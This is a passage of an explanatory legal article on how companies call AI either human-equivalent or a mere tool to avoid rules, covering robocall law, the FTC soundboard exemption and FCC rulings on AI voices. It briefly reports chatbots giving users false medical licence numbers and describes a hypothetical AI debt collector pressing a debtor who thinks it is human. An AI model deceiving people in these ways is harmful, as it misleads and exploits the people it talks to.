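# When AI Is Called Equivalent to a Human, or Only a Tool, to Avoid Regulation

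## What it means to call software equivalent to a person, or only a tool

Many legal rules are written for either a person or a machine. Medical licensing laws are written for people, while laws that restrict robocalls, which are phone calls that an automatic system places or voices, are written for machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now hold phone conversations, draft legal papers and discuss symptoms, and they do not fit either category well, so the rules that apply can depend on how a company describes its product. Companies have described an AI system as doing a human's work when a rule restricts machines, and as only a tool when a rule restricts people. Regulators and courts have had to decide whether to accept these descriptions in telemarketing, legal advice, medicine, contracts, credit and hiring.

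Both descriptions are functional equivalence claims, which are arguments that two things should get the same legal treatment because they do the same job, however differently they work. In a treat-as-human claim, the company argues that its AI system does what a person does and that the law should regulate it as it would that person. In a mere-tool claim, the company argues that the system is only an instrument, like a calculator or a book of blank forms, so rules about persons, professionals or decision-makers do not apply to it or its maker. In both cases, the company compares its software to something the law already treats leniently.

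Either claim can be made in good faith. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott defends a general version of the treat-as-human idea, which he calls AI legal neutrality, in a passage reproduced in the michaelgheller newsletter. He argues that as AI takes over roles that only people used to fill, the law will have to treat it more like people, and sometimes treat people more like AI. Abbott offers this as a default, to be abandoned when safety or accountability gives a good reason. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an article on copyright, patents and injury law, uses "functional equivalence" more narrowly. It proposes that where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's, the law should treat the two as equivalent for practical purposes, without implying that they are morally equal. These are proposals for changing the law, whereas a company that claims functional equivalence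 in a dispute is offering a reading of an existing rule, and it profits if that reading wins.

A company can claim that its software should be treated as human while accepting that it is not a legal person, because the company only wants a particular outcome under one rule. Western law distinguishes persons, who can hold rights and duties, from things, which persons own and are responsible for. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) notes that Idaho and Utah have declared by statute that AI is not a legal person. The word "agent" causes similar confusion. In a call centre, a live agent is a human caller who speaks with the called person in real time. In law, an agent is someone to whom another has delegated authority to act for them, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds an apparent consensus that a computer program cannot be one under the common law. The industry uses "AI agent" to mean software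 that carries out tasks, and that label does not determine the software's legal status.

### Which claim helps depends on the rule

A human-targeted rule is one whose wording assumes that a person acts, such as a licensing law or a rule that depends on intent. Other rules assume a machine or a tool. Either kind of rule can impose a burden or give a benefit. In each of these four cases, the company benefits from only one of the two claims, that the software is equivalent to a person or that it is only a tool.

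| | Rules about machines or tools | Rules about people |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Treat-as-human claim. A law limits calls that use an artificial voice; the company answers that its software converses as a live agent does. | Mere-tool claim. A law forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine; the company answers that software cannot practise anything. |
| Benefit | Mere-tool claim. A regulator promises not to prosecute makers of legal self-help software; the company answers that its chatbot is one more self-help program. | Treat-as-human claim. The law grants patents to inventors; the applicant names its AI system as the inventor. |

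A current dispute in Pennsylvania involves professional licensing, a burden the law places on people. In May 2026 the state sued the role-playing site Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a journalist then tried five other companion and role-playing sites, and the characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number on request. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so the claim that it is only a tool is attractive to a company in this position. But the claim is awkward when the product gives users a licence number.

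Most benefits of being classed as a tool are still only proposals. US states prohibit providing legal services without a licence. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit from a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, explains how regulators could decline to prosecute responsible AI legal tools under those rules. The institute argues for this on the grounds that most low- and middle-income Americans cannot afford legal help, and that the existing rules are vague and unevenly enforced. In states that adopt such a policy, makers of legal chatbots will have a reason to make their products fit the description of a tool.

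The table's example of an applicant seeking a benefit reserved to people comes from a real case. Stephen Thaler filed patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, and courts in the United States and Britain refused them. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* would avoid this problem by rewarding the human who brings the invention to the public, so the benefit would still go to a person.

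### One company, two descriptions

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, runs an AI service that calls people on their mobile phones, sells them life insurance and, in the same conversation, answers legal questions, such as whether a customer can still sue a former insurer.

Two laws stand in Larkfield's way. One is a real law, the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). It requires "prior express consent" for calls to mobile numbers that use an automatic dialling system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice", according to Inside Global Tech's *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026). The other is a simplified licensing law, under which no person may sell insurance or give legal advice without a licence. Larkfield has neither consent nor a licence.

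In the robocall case, Larkfield argues that its service is "like a live agent" because it listens, answers the customer's question, and stops when the customer objects, none of which a recording can do. In the licensing case, Larkfield argues that its service is "only software" because no person gave any advice and the customer consulted a program much as they would a reference book.

This sounds like a contradiction, but laying out the steps shows that it isn't one. The robocall argument needs two premises:

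1. "Artificial voice" covers only voices that cannot respond to the listener.
2. Larkfield's service responds to the listener.

The licensing argument needs two others:

3. The licensing law reaches only persons.
4. Larkfield's program is not a person.

Premises 2 and 4 are both true of the same product, because a thing can respond in real time without being a person. Premises 1 and 3 concern the meaning of two different statutes, and a court that accepts one need not reject the other. Both premises may well be wrong. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial, which contradicts premise 1. Premise 3 resembles OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person and so cannot practise law. It is obviously weak because the corporation that offers the service is a legal person. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future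 of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) explains that Illinois also has a separate statute of 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services. But if both premises are wrong, each of Larkfield's arguments would fail under its own statute, not because it conflicts with the other argument.

Courts do not always give a phrase the same meaning throughout a statute. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules. WilmerHale cautions in *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) that the holding might not extend to other parts of the Act, such as the provisions on automatic diallers, where the FCC has long treated texts as calls.

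The two claims conflict when they rest on the same fact. Suppose the licensing law depends on whether the advice fits the individual customer. Larkfield cannot consistently tell one judge that its program weighs each customer's circumstances and tell another that it only recites standard text. Similarly, if Larkfield defends its calls by showing that employees listen to every one and step in when needed, it can hardly maintain that no person took part in the advice. In American courts, the doctrine of judicial estoppel can bar a party from winning with a position clearly inconsistent with one it argued in an earlier case, usually only if the earlier court accepted that position. Advertising claims do not trigger the doctrine, but an opponent can use them as evidence.

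If both of Larkfield's arguments succeed, it needs neither the licence required of a human seller nor the consent required for a recorded message. No legislature chose that result, and it is arguably a bigger worry than the inconsistency between the arguments. *Beyond Tools and Persons* cites a warning from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that legal personhood for AI could allow people to shield themselves behind autonomous proxies, which they call "responsibility laundering". Larkfield would get some of the same protection without any change in AI's legal status.

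### Rules about how a thing works and rules about what it does

How much a functional equivalence claim can achieve also depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. A mechanism-based rule applies because of how a technology works. If a town bans petrol leaf blowers, for example, a resident can still use an equally loud electric one. A function-based rule applies because of what someone does or what effect it has, whatever the technology. If the town instead bans noise above 65 decibels at the property line, the rule covers both blowers and anything else that loud, such as a trumpet.

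The TCPA's provision on junk faxes shows how much money can depend on how a technology is classified. It prohibits unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine" unless they carry an opt-out notice, with damages of at least $500 for each fax. A chiropractic practice sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of many recipients, some of whom had a traditional fax machine while others received the same faxes by email or through a web portal. During the suit, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The trial court followed that reading and broke up the class, which left the practice with twelve faxes and $6,000, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025).

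The European Union, by contrast, chose a functional, technology-neutral definition of an AI system for its AI Act so that it would not have to keep updating the text as designs changed, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, in which road rules, for example, would depend on how safe a car is rather than how "robotic" it is. Lawmakers tend to define AI by what it does when they want a rule to outlast today's products, but they have reason to define it by how it works if they want firms to know in advance whether the rule covers them.

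The framing of a rule changes which arguments a company can use. Under a mechanism-based limit on artificial voices, the company has to show that its voice is not "artificial" in the statute's sense, and showing that customers enjoy the conversation does not help much. Under a function-based licensing rule, the claim that the software is only a tool is much weaker, because the rule applies to the work, which is the same whether a person or a program does it.

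### How much each legal source binds

Disputes over these claims involve several kinds of legal text, some far more binding than others. Statutes, passed by Congress or a state legislature, rank highest of those that matter here. Court decisions settle what a statute means, but only for lower courts. A Supreme Court reading of a federal statute binds every court in the country. An appeals court's reading binds the federal trial courts in its region, so *Steidinger* is binding in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin but only persuasive elsewhere. A trial court's decision binds the parties to the case.

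Regulations come next. An agency writes them under a power that a statute gives it, generally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A valid regulation has the force of law, and the agency can change it through the same process. In October 2026, for example, the FCC adopted new rules on how people withdraw their consent to certain automated calls, effective 25 November, as Wiley (2026) describes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls*. A declaratory ruling is more modest, because the agency only states formally how existing law applies to a situation, as the FCC did for online faxes and again for AI voices. Lawyers often class such rulings as interpretive rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* defines as rules that set out an agency's interpretation of a statute or regulation.

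Under the *Chevron* doctrine, established in 1984, federal judges had to accept an agency's "permissible" reading of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The six-justice majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves, and they give an agency's view weight only as far as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency make it persuasive. Agencies keep discretion where Congress has expressly granted it, for instance by telling an agency to define a term. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* still stand.

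*McLaughlin*, the fax case, extended this to the TCPA in 2025. Many federal courts had treated FCC orders as binding on trial judges once the sixty days for challenging them had passed. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial judges must interpret the Act for themselves, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's view. Gus Hurwitz writes in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025) that an agency's interpretation "may bind itself, but not the courts". Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Reins in Agency Power Again* lists the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices among the determinations litigants can now contest.

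The change does not always favour companies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* points out that callers who relied on a favourable FCC ruling have lost certainty too. Regulations have also become easier to challenge. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to apply a 2012 FCC rule requiring *written* consent for automated marketing calls to mobile phones, because the statute requires only "prior express consent". The court did not strike the rule down, and it still applies where courts have not rejected it, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* notes. *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts read state licensing laws, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute about federal agencies.

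Judges who look for the best reading often start with what the words meant when Congress enacted them. The Seventh Circuit did so in *Steidinger*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Aren't Calls* explains that a "telephone call" meant a voice call in 1991, before text messaging existed. Larkfield could try the same argument, since nobody in 1991 had conversational AI in mind. Its opponents would reply that "artificial" was already a broad word then and easily covers a synthetic voice.

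A staff letter ranks lowest. It gives the opinion of an agency's employees, often in reply to a business asking whether its plans are lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes the other main set of US telemarketing rules, lists several hundred such opinions, on matters as small as the labelling of light bulbs and recyclable bedding. Neither the courts nor the Commission has to follow them. Under its procedural rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Commission can reconsider its advice and revoke it where the public interest requires, and the business is then notified so that it can stop acting on it.

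## Soundboard calls and the telemarketing exemption that was granted and withdrawn

In September 2009, FTC staff issued a letter accepting a telemarketing company's functional equivalence claim. The company argued that its calls should be treated like live ones because a person listened and chose each recording the customer heard. The letter was not binding, but it shaped how the industry made its calls until the staff withdrew the exemption in November 2016. The technology, called soundboard or sometimes avatar technology, is much simpler than conversational AI, and hardly anyone disputed how it worked.

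### How a soundboard call works

A computer dials numbers from a list and, when someone answers, passes the call to an agent in a call centre. The agent usually responds by pressing buttons that play short clips recorded by a hired speaker, and listens to each reply before picking the next clip. If no clip fits, the agent can speak directly.

In 2016 the telemarketer Yodel used a soundboard system to find customers for NorthStar, a home security company. The script appears in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma. A recorded voice introduced itself as Amy, a security advisor, and asked whether the person could hear her. Further clips mentioned false alarms in the neighbourhood and rising crime, then asked whether the person owned the home.

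The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) lists the benefits that the industry claims for soundboard calls: customers hear disclosures accurately, people whose accent or disability makes them hard to understand on the phone can do the job, and call centres save money. They save money partly because an agent can start a clip on one call and turn to another while it plays. FTC staff withdrew the exemption because of this practice.

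### What the staff exempted in 2009

In 2008 the FTC amended its Telemarketing Sales Rule to prohibit "any outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message" unless the person has agreed in writing to receive such calls from that seller. It made an exception for charities that call their own members and past donors. The Commission reasoned that an unwanted call is far more intrusive when no human is on the other end. It also concluded that a reasonable consumer would find even interactive recorded messages coercive or abusive, so letting the listener respond did not exempt a recording from the rule.

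Shortly before the amendment took effect, Call Assistant, a company that used soundboards, asked the FTC's staff whether the amendment covered its calls. It wrote that its agents heard every word the customer spoke, decided what to play in reply, and could interrupt any recording at any time. Call Assistant also told the staff that an agent would handle one call at a time, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019).

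Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, replied on 11 September 2009 that the rule did not prohibit these calls. She read it as covering recorded calls that do not allow interaction "in a manner virtually indistinguishable from calls conducted by live operators". She also relied on the fact that a single agent stays with each call from beginning to end, according to the copy of her letter in WWPA's *Offshore Outsourcing & Scammer*.

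Greisman drew the "virtually indistinguishable" test from the purpose of the rule, which does not contain those words. She took that purpose to be stopping calls that turn the telephone into a one-way device for advertising. Her opinion covered only companies whose actual practices matched Call Assistant's description. But two features in that description were weaker safeguards than they appear. An agent can stay with a call from beginning to end while also handling two other calls, and an agent who is able to interrupt may never do it.

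### Why the staff withdrew the exemption

Over the next few years, consumers complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, that nobody came on the line when they asked for a person, and that some calls ended when they asked something. The staff also gathered evidence that agents were holding separate conversations with several people at once, which Call Assistant had publicly described as an advantage of its technology. Meanwhile, companies that worked this way were citing the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

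The most damaging evidence came from the industry. At a meeting in February 2016, representatives of a telemarketing trade group acknowledged that agents frequently handled several calls at once. A trade group representative also told FTC staff that no call centre would use soundboard if the FTC limited each agent to one call at a time, because the investment made sense only if agents could handle more. This account comes from the FTC, but the D.C. Circuit reports it without any sign that the industry denied it.

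Greisman revoked the 2009 letter on 10 November 2016, effective 12 May 2017, on two grounds. First, the rule applies to any outbound telemarketing call that "delivers a prerecorded message", and soundboard calls do that even when a person picks the clips. Second, companies had agents handling several calls at once. The 2009 letter had treated the recordings as a substitute for the agent's own voice, and nobody can use their own voice to hold several separate conversations at once.

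Either ground would have ended the exemption for most companies. If conduct had been the only problem, a call centre that kept each agent to one call at a time could have gone on as before, but the wording of the rule prevented this. Greisman considered some one-to-one calls, in which an agent plays an offer and transfers anyone who says yes to the seller. The Cato Institute quotes her conclusion that these were "indistinguishable from standard lead generation robocalls".

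The argument from the wording also implies that the 2009 letter was wrong when it was issued, since the rule already contained those words. The staff judged calls in 2009 by whether they worked like a live conversation, and in 2016 by whether they played a recording. Under the 2016 reading, companies could still use soundboard without written consent to answer incoming calls and to make non-sales calls, such as surveys.

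### The Soundboard Association's lawsuit

The Soundboard Association, a trade group for companies that make or use the technology, sued the FTC in January 2017. It complained at length that the staff had misread the rule but did not ask the court to overturn the letter for that reason. It claimed instead that the letter amounted to a new regulation, which the FTC could adopt only after publishing a draft and taking comments, and that the rule violated the First Amendment. The First Amendment claim rested on the charity exception, which let fundraisers play recordings to past donors but not to new ones.

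Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both claims in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017). He held that the letter withdrawing the exemption only interpreted an existing rule and so needed no public comment. The 2009 letter granting the exemption had also been an interpretive rule, and an agency that grants an exemption informally can withdraw it the same way. On the speech claim, he found that the charity exception depended on whom the charity called rather than on what it said.

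Mehta reached these questions only because he considered the letter to be, in practice, the FTC's final decision. The appeals court disagreed. Federal law allows this kind of suit only against "final agency action", and in April 2018 two of the three judges held that the staff letter was not final, because the Commission had never voted on it and could still reject it. They vacated Mehta's ruling and dismissed the case without deciding the First Amendment claim or whether a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message. They also commented that nobody could reasonably have relied on the 2009 letter to make simultaneous calls, because Call Assistant had not mentioned such calls when it requested the opinion.

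Judge Patricia Millett dissented, pointing out that FTC staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the agency's website, that the regulations offered no appeal from the staff to the Commission, and that each violation could cost a company roughly $40,000. A company that thought the staff were wrong had to stop its calls or risk ruinous penalties to find out whether it was right. This is a strong complaint about access to the courts, but it doesn't show that soundboard calls are like live ones.

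The Association asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court refused in one sentence (*Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2019). JD Supra (2019) says the FTC's interpretation "held up on appeal", which is true only in the sense that no appeals judge ruled on it. In practice, the staff's position stood. After the 2018 decision, the FTC (2018) told marketers that its message had not changed and that they needed each consumer's written consent before making a soundboard sales call.

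### The same question under the TCPA

The TCPA requires consent for calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message". The FCC had never exempted soundboard, and NorthStar petitioned it for a favourable ruling in January 2019. At the time, NorthStar and Yodel were defending a class action over the 2016 campaign, brought by Robert Braver after Yodel called his home.

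The recording of Braver's call hurt the companies badly. When he asked which company was calling, he heard a recorded question about whether he was a US citizen. He said yes and repeated his question, and then heard another recording, about whether his home had at least two bedrooms. Later he explained at some length that he did not understand the point about false alarms in his neighbourhood. The reply was "That's fine", followed by one last question about whether he had a security system.

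The defendants conceded that these were telemarketing calls and that they had no consent. They argued that the TCPA covers only calls that deliver "a message", and that their clips delivered several. Judge Stephen Friot rejected this argument, citing a general federal statute under which the singular normally includes the plural. He added that someone who asks whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday should be told "yes" even if there were two.

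The companies' more serious argument was that Congress had been worried about machines that cannot interact with people, and that a soundboard agent can. Friot answered that the TCPA contains no exception for calls in which a human takes part, and that Braver's call involved exactly the preprogrammed responses that had worried Congress. The companies warned that his reading would also cover a disabled caller who speaks through a voice generator. He set that concern aside because such a call would involve an "artificial" voice, and the case concerned a "prerecorded" one.

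Friot held both companies liable in July 2019. Yodel had made the calls as NorthStar's legal agent, so NorthStar was responsible for them too. NorthStar had reviewed the script, supplied the zip codes to call and told Yodel when to speed up or slow down. Yodel had made almost 78 million calls, which produced about 150 new customers. After the plaintiffs' expert removed every call in which a recording might not have played, 252,765 remained in the class action. At the TCPA's minimum of $500 a call, damages would come to about $126 million. In November Friot refused to break up the class and corrected only a footnote in his ruling (Justia, *Braver et al v. Northstar Alarm Services LLC et al*, 2019).

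Two months after the July ruling, Yodel filed an FCC petition. According to the National Law Review, it argued that clips "selected and presented by a human operator in real-time" are not a prerecorded message, and that the FCC's 1992 order had meant calls recorded from start to finish. Klein Moynihan Turco's *Does Soundboard Technology Comply with TCPA and TSR* adds that Yodel cited a federal appeals court decision as permitting live agents to play taped messages. Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2019) reports that, as a fallback, Yodel asked the FCC to waive the requirement for its soundboard calls made before 12 May 2017, when the FTC's exemption ended. The waiver would have covered every call in Braver's case.

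Consumer groups opposed both petitions. Saunders (2019), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, argued that the TCPA covers any use of a prerecorded voice, not only fully recorded messages. In its *Yodel Petition Comments*, the organisation added that the Senate, in its report on the bill, had foreseen live callers playing recordings and expected them to get the person's consent first.

The FCC's consumer bureau denied both petitions in December 2020. It ruled that soundboard callers "use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message" even though a human chooses the clips (quoted in JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules*). The ruling concerned calls to homes, but Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) notes that the TCPA's limits on calls to mobile phones use the same phrase. Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges no longer have to follow such a ruling, but Friot had already reached the same result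 from the statute's words. The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices relied on the word "artificial" rather than "prerecorded".

### The industry's best argument

Braver's call makes the industry's position look worse than it is. The Soundboard Association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018) describes a soundboard call as a live, two-way dialogue between two people, no different from a call in which the caller reads from a script. Suppose two agents each handle one call at a time with the same script. One reads a required disclosure aloud, and the other plays a recording of the same words at the same moment. Only the second call needs written consent, though it is hard to say what that customer has lost. The second agent may also have a disability that makes speaking difficult. The Association added that the FTC had never defined "prerecorded message" and could have punished abusive companies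 under its existing rules, such as the one against leaving a customer on the line without an agent.

This is a good argument for one-to-one calls. But if the trade group representative was right, call centres would not have paid to use soundboard that way. An agent earns the same hourly wage with or without the software, so most of the saving comes from handling a second and third call at the same time. The 2009 letter exempted companies on the condition that their calls resembled live ones, but left them with a financial reason to make the calls less like live ones. Yodel's campaign took roughly half a million calls to win one customer, which leaves little money for an agent to give each person close attention.

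Customers could not check whether the condition was being met, because someone who gets a strange answer cannot know how many other people the agent is talking to. The staff had no routine way of knowing either, and according to the D.C. Circuit the industry did not volunteer the information. The staff could perhaps have asked for records, since the Association itself told the Supreme Court that soundboard software makes any violation during a call trackable and reportable. A narrower exemption could therefore have required logs showing one agent to one call, though by the trade representative's account few call centres would have wanted such an exemption.

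## AI voices on the telephone

The soundboard disputes were about the word "prerecorded". A conversational AI system usually plays no recording. It transcribes what the customer says, composes a reply and synthesizes the speech on the spot. Whether a company needs consent for such a call therefore depends mostly on whether the voice counts as "artificial", the TCPA's other term.

### What the TCPA forbids

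The Act requires consent for calls to home lines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice "to deliver a message", and for calls to mobile phones that use either such a voice or an automatic dialling system. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can exempt others. The Supreme Court read the definition of a dialling system narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), so the voice is often the only feature of a sales call that triggers the mobile-phone rule.

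Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice", but it did set damages for unlawful calls. A recipient can sue for $500 per violation, or for their actual loss if that is larger, and a judge can raise the award to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. If Larkfield, the hypothetical insurance seller, placed 20,000 AI calls without consent, it could owe between $10 million and $30 million.

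### Who claimed that AI equals a live agent

Recorded sales calls are irritating partly because the listener can't ask the recording anything or tell it to stop. Conversational AI can respond to both. Consumer Reports (2024), in comments supporting stricter rules, stressed that the new voice tools are much more fluent in conversation. A company can therefore argue that its AI calls lack the fault Congress objected to in 1991, and that the law should treat them like calls from a live agent.

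The FCC raised this argument before any company did, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), a notice asking for public comment. The agency recalled that it had turned down the soundboard companies for two reasons: the TCPA "does not carve such functional equivalents out from its dictates", and the companies had not shown that their technology performed as a live agent does. Better technology might overcome the second objection, so the FCC asked whether AI might reduce the nuisance by acting as the functional equivalent of a live agent, which factors would decide whether a system met that standard, and whether the Act allowed such an exception at all.

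It also asked whether AI would let callers place more calls by removing the need to hire and train people. The prospect of more calls is probably the best objection to the claim that AI callers should be treated as human. A live agent holds one conversation at a time, so wages limit how many people a company can afford to call. Software that talks as well as a person removes that limit. One AI call may be no worse than one human call, but a household that receives ten of them in a day is worse off, even if the AI answers questions politely every time.

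None of the comments described in Communications Daily's *USTelecom, CTIA Say Members Are Already Using AI Against Robocalls* (2023) claimed that an AI voice is equivalent to a human caller. USTelecom, a trade group for telephone companies, wanted the FCC to clarify that the TCPA applies to AI voices. Numeracle, a call-security company, wanted a ban on artificial voices that claim to be live humans. The fullest statement of the equivalence argument came from 26 State Attorneys General (2024), who wanted the FCC to reject it. They warned that the FCC's questions might act as a "stamp of approval" for businesses that flood people with calls on the theory that their AI is the "functional equivalent of a live agent". They did not name a business that had made this argument.

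This silence is not very surprising, because most of the companies in that group carry, label or block calls, and robocalls cost them money. Business groups with more to gain from an exemption also accepted that the Act covers AI voices, because this helped them resist new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the FCC's eventual ruling a helpful clarification and sufficient by itself. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2024), two trade associations for communications companies, argued that callers already needed consent to use a cloned voice, so requiring separate consent for AI would make them ask twice.

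### The FCC's ruling of February 2024

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes. Within weeks, the FCC unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirming that the limits in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) cover "current AI technologies that generate human voices".

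The FCC's central reason was that cloned and similar voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". Commissioner Geoffrey Starks made the same point in a separate statement: "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?" The FCC also held, as the attorneys general had argued, that the Act has no exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". It conceded that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone. But Congress had found that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", so the FCC let each person decide whether to consent to AI calls.

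Under the ruling, a company can still place AI calls if it has consent, identifies itself at the start and, in a marketing call, offers a way to opt out of further ones.

The FCC also relied on its 2020 soundboard decision, which held that a live agent's presence did not exempt calls that used recordings. That decision strongly supports the refusal of a live-agent exception, since an AI call involves even less human participation than a soundboard call. It is little help on whether a voice generated on the spot is "artificial", because soundboard clips were recordings and the FCC had no need to interpret that word. On the meaning of "artificial", the agency cited *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), where the Ninth Circuit appeals court described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". That case was about text messages, which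 the court held contain no voice, so its remark about AI did not affect the outcome.

The FCC noted that "[n]o commenter opposes these conclusions". The lack of opposition made the ruling easy to adopt, but it meant the agency never had to answer a company seriously arguing the other side.

### The 2024 proposal and people who speak through a device

Six months later the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The proposal would define an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses computational technology or machine learning, such as a large language model, to process natural language and communicate with the called person through text or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". It would not affect companies that use AI to answer incoming calls, and neither does the TCPA. When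 asking for consent, callers would have to tell people that it may cover AI-generated calls, and they would have to disclose the AI at the start of each call.

The definition repeats the words "artificial or prerecorded voice", so it would not close any gap in the statute. If a company persuaded a judge that its voice was neither, its calls would fall outside both the TCPA's consent requirement and the new disclosure rules.

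The trade associations and the consumer groups disagreed about disclosure. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance thought that another announcement at the start of every call would mostly annoy people. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), written with three other groups, proposed stricter rules for calls that hold a conversation or imitate a particular person or organisation. It would have exempted simple calls, such as appointment reminders, because it makes no difference to the listener whether a recording or a synthetic voice reads out the time. One example of a call needing stricter rules is an AI system that questions a debtor, who believes the caller is human, to work out how much they can pay, then presses for the money. On this view, the ability to converse, which is the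 whole basis for the claim that AI calls should be treated like human ones, is a reason to regulate them more strictly.

The proposal also addressed a problem that the 2024 ruling had made more pressing. Some people with speech disabilities make calls by typing words that a device speaks aloud. If a voice counts as artificial whenever no person is speaking, they might need prior consent to call a friend. The judge in the soundboard case against NorthStar and Yodel had set this concern aside because that case involved recordings.

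The FCC's main proposal was to exempt calls by people with a speech or hearing disability who use any technology, AI or not, to communicate by telephone. They would not have to prove the disability, and they could not use the exemption for advertising or telemarketing. For mobile phones, Congress allows the FCC to exempt only calls that are "not charged to the called party", and the agency admitted that callers could hardly be expected to know who pays for incoming minutes. It also asked whether it could instead define "artificial or prerecorded voice" to exclude assistive devices.

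INCOMPAS, the Cloud Communications Alliance and the consumer groups all favoured changing the definition, though they agreed on little else. The trade associations also wanted any exemption to cover telemarketing, so that a disabled person could hold a sales job. The claim that such a caller's synthetic voice is functionally equivalent to speech is sympathetic and fairly good, because the caller chooses every word and so, in an ordinary sense, is speaking. But a soundboard agent also chooses every clip, and the FCC asked how it could reconcile the new definition with its soundboard decision without opening a loophole for telemarketers. An exemption avoids this problem because it depends on who is calling and why, so the FCC would not have to decide that the same synthetic sound is artificial in one call and natural in another.

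The FCC has not finished its AI robocall proceeding, which its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) still listed under "Long-Term Actions" in August 2026. Meanwhile some callers are asking for a waiver, which is useful only to callers the rules cover, instead of arguing that the rules don't apply to them. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, requested a waiver for unsolicited political calls to mobile phones in artificial or prerecorded voices. The group argued that the rules are outdated and dampen free speech, and that AI calls could reach voters in more languages and improve polling. Consumer advocates opposed the request, and Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable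 voices.

### What *McLaughlin* changed for AI calls

Before *McLaughlin*, the fax case, many trial judges would have treated the AI ruling as binding, because the sixty days for challenging it ran out in spring 2024. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the Hobbs Act, which sets this deadline, governs suits to overturn an order before it is enforced, and does not bind trial judges to the FCC's reading of the TCPA when one private party later sues another for damages. The three dissenters thought that a judge who rejects the FCC's reading is in effect ruling on the order's validity, which Congress had reserved to the appeals courts.

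Larkfield could therefore now ask a trial judge to hold that the FCC was wrong about AI voices. Some judges have rejected much older FCC readings. The FCC has treated text messages as calls since 2003, but Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* describes a growing split among trial courts over that reading since *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*. In February 2026, for example, a federal court in Georgia dismissed a suit against 1-800-Flowers over marketing texts to numbers on the do-not-call list.

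The AI ruling has some persuasive weight because it agrees with the FCC's earlier soundboard decision, though its brief reasoning and uncontested record weaken it. A company would still be unwise to ignore it, because a caller who knew of the ruling would find it harder to argue that a violation was innocent, and this could triple the damages.

### Is a voice that answers in real time "artificial"?

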